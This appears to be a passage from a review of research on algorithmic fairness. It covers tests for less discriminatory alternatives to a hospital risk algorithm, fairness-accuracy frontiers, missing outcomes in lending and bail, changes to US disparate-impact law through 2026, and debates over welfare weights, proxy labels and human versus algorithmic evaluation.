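Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital data described earlier, which cover 43,202 White patients and 5,582 Black patients. This time they studied the commercial algorithm the hospital used. It gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile in its intensive care programme. The alternatives also had to enrol about 3% of patients and, like the existing algorithm, did not use race.

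The measure of accuracy was the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year. A higher number means places went to sicker people. The measure of unfairness was the difference between the averages for Black and White enrolled patients. Under the existing algorithm, enrolled Black patients were sicker on average than enrolled White patients, which suggests that the algorithm was passing over Black patients who were as sick as some of the White patients it enrolled.

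Auerbach and colleagues used half the data to train a model that predicts each patient's number of illnesses. The model was a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. They compared it with the hospital's algorithm on the other half of the data. The table gives averages over seven such splits.

| Chronic illnesses per enrolled patient | Hospital's algorithm | Random forest |
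|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| White patients | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The random forest did better on all three measures in every split. The median p-value was 0.0001, far below the 0.025 needed to reject at the 5% level. Two simpler methods, both forms of linear regression, gave nearly identical results.

Auerbach and colleagues then raised the thresholds to estimate how much improvement the data could support. The gap could shrink by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. Without widening the gap, they could establish accuracy gains of up to 9% for both groups. They conclude that large gains in fairness are possible without giving up accuracy, but that they can't establish the reverse. The 9% limit probably comes from the results for Black patients. Their measured accuracy gain was about 16%, compared with 43% for White patients, and the estimate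 is less certain because there were far fewer of them. Larger gains may exist that this sample is too small to confirm.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that the inputs in these data are skewed towards White patients. That finding used a different outcome and measure, and in any case skewed inputs force a choice between fairness and accuracy only once an algorithm is on the frontier. The hospital's algorithm was well short of the frontier. It predicted healthcare costs, although the programme was meant to help people who were ill.

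The result depends on accepting that the hospital's aim is to predict illness. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by healthcare costs instead, and left the fairness measure unchanged, they could not reject the null that the algorithm can't be improved. (Their sentence on this point states the reverse of the null they test elsewhere, apparently by mistake.) A hospital would therefore have a much better defence if it persuaded a court that predicting costs was a legitimate aim, a question the test can't settle.

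### What a failure to reject means

A rejection is valid however crude the search was, because the candidate has beaten the existing algorithm on data not used to choose it. A failure to reject is much harder to interpret, because there may be no better algorithm, the sample may be too small to confirm one, or the search may have missed it. Another analyst with a better search method might reject the null on the same data.

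Auerbach and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears in very large samples if the search method is sure to find an improvement whenever one exists. They suggest some candidates for linear algorithms but leave open which methods have this property in practice. So a firm that tests its own algorithm and fails to reject has not shown that no alternative exists, especially since it had little reason to search hard. A regulator given this result should ask what search method the firm used, how many people from the smaller group were in the sample, and which alternatives the firm ruled out beforehand.

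### Estimating the frontier from limited data

Liu and Molinari estimate the whole frontier. For every possible pair of weights on the two groups' errors, they estimate how far the achievable set extends in the direction those weights define. Together these estimates trace the set's edge, which includes the frontier. An analyst can then test whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier and estimate how far it is from the fairest point. But Auerbach and colleagues note that the method assumes any algorithm is allowed, so it can't handle a fixed number of places. Limited data can also leave a lender with a different balance between the groups from the one it chose. Fallah and colleagues show that when a lender fits one linear model to a finite sample, the estimation error can raise one group's errors while lowering the other's, even if the overall loss is small. The distance from the intended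 point shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people. If the groups differ greatly in what predicts default, and the lender can't learn about its applicants' characteristics from other sources, it should collect repayment data on similar numbers of people from each group.

### When nobody sees the outcome

The hospital recorded illnesses for all its patients, whether or not they got a place, but lenders and courts lack outcomes for the people they refused or detained. This missing data can make the existing system look better than it is. If many detained defendants would have behaved well, an algorithm that recommends detaining them makes mistakes that never appear in the data. In an October 2026 draft, Liu and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this.

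One approach makes no assumption about how the lender or judge chose. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. Only the accuracy measure depends on the missing outcomes. Wherever an outcome is missing, Liu and colleagues assume that the existing algorithm's decision would have been right, which is the assumption most favourable to it. If the algorithm is still off the frontier, it is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are.

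Suppose an algorithm refuses every loan applicant with a certain record, but loan officers used to decide these cases by hand. Out of 100 such applicants in each group, the officers approved 60, and 54 of those repaid. The assumption most favorable to the algorithm is that the other 40 would all have defaulted. Even then, refusing all 100 would be wrong 54 times, and approving them all would be wrong 46 times. Approving them is therefore more accurate for both groups, and if the record is more common in the group with fewer approvals, it can also narrow the gap in approval rates. If the officers had approved only 50 in each group and 45 had repaid, refusing everyone could be wrong as few as 45 times and approving everyone as many as 55, so the data would not show which is more accurate.

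Liu and colleagues also prove a stronger result. When the existing algorithm fails this check, a single alternative makes fewer mistakes for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes, and its gap is no wider. They show how to construct this alternative, which doesn't need group identity as an input. This is about as much as a challenger could hope for, but so far it is only theory. The statistical test for this case, the software and the applications to real data are still in progress.

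The other way assumes that people whose outcomes are visible are no different from others with the same recorded inputs. An analyst can then reweight the data. If a bank approved a quarter of applicants with thin credit files, each one approved counts four times. Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues can estimate the frontier and provide a complete test for a less discriminatory alternative. The assumption is reasonable if approvals were partly random, or if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. It is doubtful for bail, where a judge may release a defendant because of something said at the hearing that nobody wrote down.

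Neither method works if nobody with a given record was ever approved, which is the situation of a lender that has always followed its own algorithm. Such a lender could produce the missing evidence by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

### The law in late 2026

Auerbach and colleagues describe US law as of January 2025. The federal government has since largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules in that law. An executive order of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to make enforcing these rules a low priority, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability From Title VI*.

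The biggest change is in federally funded programmes. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, and the Department of Transportation later did the same. The Justice Department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims under Title VI (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*). Private plaintiffs can't bring these claims themselves, because the Supreme Court left enforcement of the regulations to the funding agencies in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

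In the hospital example, Auerbach and colleagues thought the Department of Health and Human Services would probably be the enforcer if the hospital took federal funds, and that their result would let an agency reject a business necessity defence. The statistics are as strong as before, but under the executive order the department must give such a case low priority. Courts that use bail algorithms are in a similar position. A defendant can still bring a constitutional claim, but must prove intentional discrimination.

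The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 rule restricting special purpose credit programmes also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had said the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The Bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

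The credit rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such suit, according to the title of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Fair Housing Act, a separate law, also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

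Employment law has changed least. Congress wrote the three steps into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an executive order can't remove them. Federal enforcement has become a low priority, but workers and rejected applicants can still sue. They are now the people in the US most likely to need a test like this one.

Some states have done the opposite. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring or promotion when it has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover housing and credit as well as jobs.

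The European Union relies more on paperwork. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the AI Act requires technical documentation, logging, and appropriate accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. The Act doesn't require anyone to search for a less discriminatory algorithm. The nearest equivalent is in EU equality law, which requires a practice that disadvantages a protected group to be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

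### Who may collect the data

All of these methods require data on each person's group, even when the algorithm doesn't use that data. An audit is therefore still possible when race can't be used in decisions, though a ban on recording race can prevent one.

US lenders face the tightest limits, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask applicants about race or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, since federal law requires lenders to collect and report this information. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also requires lenders to collect data on applications from small firms, including the race and sex of their main owners, but under the CFPB's latest rule they need not comply until 1 January 2028. Both sets of data show who got a loan but not who repaid it, so an auditor would have to match them with the lender's own records.

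For car loans, credit cards and most other consumer credit, a lender may ask about race or sex only in narrow circumstances, such as a self-test of its compliance with the Act. The 2026 rule may have weakened that exception. If the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, as the Bureau now maintains, a study of disparate impact less clearly counts as a test of compliance. Rather than ask, auditors often guess a borrower's race from surname and address, and wrong guesses can distort the measured gap.

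Employers have more freedom, because Title VII doesn't stop them recording applicants' race and sex. Many already ask for both on a voluntary form that the people making the hiring decision don't see. Applicants who decline to answer are missing from the data, however, and may differ from those who reply. Arrest and jail records usually include race and sex, so for bail decisions the bigger obstacle is missing data on outcomes. EU law gives data on ethnic origin special protection, but the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data, with safeguards, when they cannot detect and correct bias in any other way.

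## What economic theory contributes and what critics dispute

Data on race and sex can show how large the gap in errors between groups is, but not how much accuracy a regulator should give up to narrow it. Liang's theory helps a policy debate mainly by separating these two questions. When two officials disagree about a rule that narrows the gap by raising both groups' errors, they can check whether the inputs are balanced or skewed. If the inputs are balanced, the rule's defender has overlooked a better rule; if they are skewed, the defender may care more about the gap.

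Liang and colleagues take no position on which preferences are right. They leave open whether regulators should make a change, even on test scores and on race in medical algorithms.

The theory also accounts for how a firm responds to a rule. Much computer science research on fairness adds a constraint to the training of an algorithm, which assumes that whoever wants the constraint also controls the algorithm. In Liang's work, the regulator faces a firm that has its own aims and pursues them as best it can with the information it gets. Other economists also start from this assumption but would have the regulator intervene at a different point.

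### Inputs, audits or decisions

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) begins with a planner who controls everything, has a limited number of places to fill, and values a good outcome more highly in the protected group. The planner's best policy is to predict each applicant's outcome as accurately as possible, using every input including group identity, and to account for equity only by applying a different cutoff to each group. If a success in the protected group counts 1.25 times as much as one elsewhere, and other applicants need a 75% predicted chance of success, applicants from the protected group need 60%.

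They then suppose that firms make the decisions and that some firms are prejudiced. The regulator can't tell which ones, and knows less than the firms about which inputs predict success. It can only ban inputs. Allowing an input helps unprejudiced firms choose better applicants, but also gives prejudiced firms another way to screen out the protected group. The best set of bans therefore involves a kind of disparate-impact test, in which the regulator checks whether an input predicts success well enough to justify how well it predicts group membership.

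Algorithms make this easier only if the regulator can see enough of how they work. If a firm discloses its decision rule, the regulator can check whether the firm obeys the bans. With human decision-makers, it would have to infer the rule from past decisions, and the number of decisions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But the regulator can't tell from a disclosed rule whether a firm uses an input to predict or to exclude people. To find out, it must audit the training data and procedures and learn which inputs are predictive. Rambachan and colleagues find that a regulator with this power should let firms use every predictive input. A firm that uses an unpredictive one must be doing so to exclude people.

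This is compatible with Liang's example, in which an egalitarian regulator bans a predictive signal, because the two regulators object to different things. In this part of their model, Rambachan and colleagues assume that the regulator ranks applicants as an unprejudiced firm would, so the regulator only needs to stop prejudice. Liang's lender isn't prejudiced, and the regulator in her example objects to the gap that remains when the lender pursues only accuracy. An audit would clear the signal in that example because the signal predicts repayment, but the gap of 0.4 would remain.

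The audit result also depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the groups don't differ on average once the relevant characteristics are known. The other is that firms can't manipulate which inputs look predictive in the data. A firm might do this by choosing which outcomes to record or which past customers to include.

Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, wants regulators to worry less about algorithms and more about the institutions and incentives around them. Like Rambachan and colleagues' planner, Gans would let algorithms use all available information and would pursue fairness by setting a separate cutoff for each group, based on explicit welfare weights. Regulators might audit disparities in outcomes, issue guidelines on cutoffs and require firms to disclose their criteria.

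Gans argues that a difference between two groups' average predictions comes from a real difference in outcomes, errors in measuring those outcomes, or errors in estimating the model. Better data and methods can reduce the errors. Forcing the averages to be equal also removes the part of the gap that reflects a real difference, so scarce places go to people who benefit less from them.

This proposal has the advantage of requiring somebody to state the welfare weights openly. Gans stresses incentives, but the formal model has one planner filling a fixed number of places and no firm that might respond to a rule. Gans also says the approach fits anti-discrimination law better than fairness constraints do. That is hard to accept, since openly using different cutoffs for different races is disparate treatment. Liang's proposal to add noise to one group's data faces a similar problem, while audits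 and ordinary input bans avoid it because they apply the same rule to everybody.

Many of Gans's empirical claims have no citation. Gans says the frontier paper shows that gains of 10–30% in accuracy and fairness are possible, but that figure does not appear in the main text of the paper's May 2024 version. Gans also goes too far in treating the frontier as evidence against fairness constraints in general. A regulator who caps the gap between two groups' errors and then minimises the average error ends up on Liang's frontier, even when skewed inputs mean that meeting the cap raises both groups' errors.

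### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

People who agree that fairness matters may still want different algorithms. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) compares two ways to define a fair algorithm. Computer scientists often look for the most accurate algorithm that satisfies a statistical constraint. Economists and philosophers in the tradition of John Harsanyi and John Rawls ask what rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. Choosing an unequal society would then be a gamble, so people who dislike risk would prefer a more equal one.

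Liang and Lu apply this idea to groups. Their welfare designer maximises

Σ p_g·φ(U_g)

where p_g is group g's share of the population and U_g is its average utility. The function φ always rises with utility, but it may rise more slowly as utility grows, which represents a dislike of risk. If φ is the square root and the groups are equally large, utilities of 2 and 2 are better than 1 and 3, although the total is the same.

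In their main example, a doctor must decide whom to treat and knows only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to. Suppose 80% of the high-need group need treatment and 20% of the low-need group do. Utility is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rule | Correct in high-need group | Correct in low-need group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only the high-need group | 80% | 80% | 80% |
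| Treat everybody | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Treat a random half of each group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The welfare designer chooses the top row, however much they dislike risk. That rule violates equalized odds, a common fairness constraint under which the chance of treatment must be the same in both groups among patients who need it, and also among patients who don't. Since the doctor sees only group identity, satisfying the constraint means treating the same share of each group. Any gain in accuracy for one group is then an equal loss for the other, and the average stays at 50%. Relaxing the constraint moderately doesn't resolve the conflict, because the welfare rule treats everybody in one group and nobody in the other.

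An obvious drawback of the welfare rule is that nobody in the low-need group gets treatment, including the fifth who need it. The example counts missing a needed treatment as no worse than giving an unnecessary one. If it were more than four times as bad, the welfare designer would treat everybody, and the rule would satisfy equalized odds.

Changing the utilities can't remove the conflict in general, though. Proposition 1 covers equalized odds and three other constraints: equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, and equal shares of each group receiving the treatment. For any of these constraints, any measure of accuracy, and any welfare designer whose best decision depends on the person's type, the two approaches choose different rules in at least one population.

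Liang and Lu caution that the two approaches may still agree about a particular population. For example, if 80% of each group needed treatment, treating everybody would satisfy both approaches. They conclude that statistical constraints need a justification other than the veil of ignorance, not that the constraints are misguided.

The same reasoning casts doubt on part of Liang's own frontier, although Liang and Lu don't say so. Because φ always rises with utility, a person behind the veil never accepts higher errors for both groups. But with skewed inputs, the frontier can include rules that raise errors for both groups, such as refusing every loan applicant. People who didn't know their group wouldn't choose such a rule, so a regulator who wants one has to argue that inequality between groups is bad in itself, even when removing it makes both groups worse off.

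### Is the trade-off a false choice?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from a modelling choice. In their view, researchers set the two against each other in an optimisation problem and then treat the opposition as a fact. They add that talk of the "cost of fairness" puts fairness on the defensive, when one could equally speak of the cost of accuracy.

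In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, an unedited conference draft, Cofone (2025) argues that developers can often choose a fairer model with little loss of accuracy, because they can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but distribute their mistakes differently between groups.

Liang's model can accommodate these points, since it doesn't assume that fairness and accuracy conflict. Whether they do depends on the inputs, and the diabetes data show almost no conflict. If group identity is statistically unrelated to both the inputs and the true type, the frontier is a single point and every regulator in Liang's class wants the same errors. Cofone's argument about multiple models also fits, because a firm that can make its algorithm fairer without losing accuracy hasn't reached the frontier, as was true of the hospital.

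Cofone's main argument, which is harder to answer, is that developers measure accuracy against a recorded outcome that is only a proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. Developers of bail algorithms, for example, use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, which they can't observe directly. Cofone cites a meta-analysis that found Black suspects are consistently more likely to be arrested than White suspects. An algorithm can therefore predict rearrest accurately and still exaggerate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend, and more arrest data wouldn't correct this.

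Suppose 30 out of every 100 defendants in each group would reoffend if released, and police would catch 20 of the 30 in the Blue group but only 10 of the 30 in the Red group. An algorithm that predicts rearrest perfectly makes no mistakes when measured against arrest records, but it is wrong about 10% of Blue defendants and 20% of Red ones when measured against actual reoffending. If a court detains everyone the algorithm flags, twice as many Blue defendants as Red ones go to jail, although the groups are equally likely to reoffend. Anyone who estimated the frontier from arrest records would conclude that this algorithm couldn't be improved.

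Cooper and Abrams describe a similar problem in lending. Lenders that practised redlining refused qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters, and a model trained on those labels repeats the mistake.

Liang's theorems still hold in these cases, because the true type Y can be whatever the regulator cares about, including reoffending. However, nobody has data on Y. Rambachan and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which the planner starts with beliefs about how the recorded outcome relates to the true one and uses them to correct the predictions. Even badly biased data are then useful, unless the planner thinks the two outcomes are unrelated. But the planner must spell out those beliefs in full, and the slides include the question of whether that is reasonable.

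Cofone's objection therefore limits how far the theory can separate facts from values. Somebody has to decide which outcome matters before measuring the frontier, and that decision can determine the result, as choosing between illness and cost did for the hospital.

### What equal errors leave out

Even with perfect data on the right outcome, equal errors may not be enough. A bail algorithm that predicted reoffending perfectly would have zero errors for both groups and therefore no gap between them, so no regulator in Liang's class could prefer another algorithm. It might still detain 30% of one group and 10% of the other. If that difference stems from a long history of unequal schooling and work, the algorithm perpetuates the effects of that history.

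Liang and colleagues concede in a footnote that perfect prediction for both groups does nothing about the historical inequities that led the groups to offend at different rates. They also acknowledge Kasy and Abebe's (2021) point that an algorithm can be fair within one narrow decision and still preserve or worsen inequality more widely. They leave the longer-run effects to future work, along with feedback loops in which one algorithm's decisions shape the data used to train the next.

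Their framework offers a limited remedy in the extension that uses different losses for fairness and accuracy. A regulator could measure fairness by detention rates, and the perfect algorithm would then show a gap of 20 percentage points. That gap would reveal the inequality but not its cause, and the measure would still cover only one decision.

Cooper and Abrams also question whether collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable way to reduce the trade-off. A regulator who shares this doubt faces a difficult choice, because the statistical tests for a better algorithm have little power when the sample includes few people from the smaller group.

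### Would a human evaluator do better?

People who distrust algorithms often want a person to decide instead so that they can explain their circumstances. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) examines how much that opportunity is worth.

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, each person has a long list of yes-or-no traits that together determine their type, such as how ill they are. Every evaluator sees the standard traits, such as a patient's symptoms and test results. The algorithm also sees a large share of the nonstandard traits, such as sleep patterns or finances, and it sees the same ones for everyone. A human evaluator sees a smaller share, but conversation can bring out different traits for each person. The model assumes that the conversation reveals whichever traits help that person most, which favors the human evaluator. The value of context is how much this raises the person's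 payoff above what they would get from an evaluator who sees only the standard traits.

Theorem 1 makes two assumptions about what people know. The first is that people don't know which nonstandard traits matter or in which direction. The second is that adding traits to the list makes the type more complicated to describe but no easier to predict overall. The theorem shows that under these assumptions the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of traits grows.

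Suppose there are 20 nonstandard traits and the human can learn up to two of them. There are 211 possible sets of traits to reveal, and some are more flattering than others. For each set, the evaluator averages over at least 262,144 possible combinations of the traits that remain hidden. Averages over so many cases differ very little, so it hardly matters which traits the human learns. As the list of traits grows, the number of possible sets rises exponentially, but the differences between the averages shrink fast enough to outweigh this.

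Theorem 2 compares the two evaluators. It also assumes that a person's expected payoff is a smooth function of the evaluation, with enough curvature relative to its slope. If the function is convex, the person benefits from a more accurate evaluation, as a patient who wants the right diagnosis does, and should prefer the algorithm once there are enough traits. Under mild conditions, just 14 traits are enough if the human sees 10% of them and the algorithm sees 90%.

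If a person's payoff is a concave function of the evaluation, the person should prefer the human evaluator. An example is a risk-averse worker whose wage equals the evaluation. The worker prefers the human because the human learns less, which makes the wage less risky. This preference doesn't depend on context helping the worker, since the result holds even if the conversation reveals the traits that hurt the worker most.

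These results don't settle whether a hospital or court should replace people with algorithms. The model leaves out bias, the value of an explanation, and information that only the human has, and it assumes that both evaluators interpret what they see correctly. It also doesn't divide people into groups, so it can't show which evaluator would produce a smaller gap in errors between groups.

The result can also fail when people know which of their traits matter. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient with a possible thyroid condition who lived near Chernobyl during the nuclear disaster. The patient knows this raises the risk, and telling a doctor could change the diagnosis. Context can also be valuable if so few traits matter that a person can mention all of them in one conversation.

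Many people who challenge a decision are in a similar position to that patient. A loan applicant who missed payments during a hospital stay knows exactly what to tell the lender. The theorem gives a regulator no reason to deny that applicant a chance to explain, though a form that lets applicants add such facts to the algorithm's inputs might work as well as a human reviewer.
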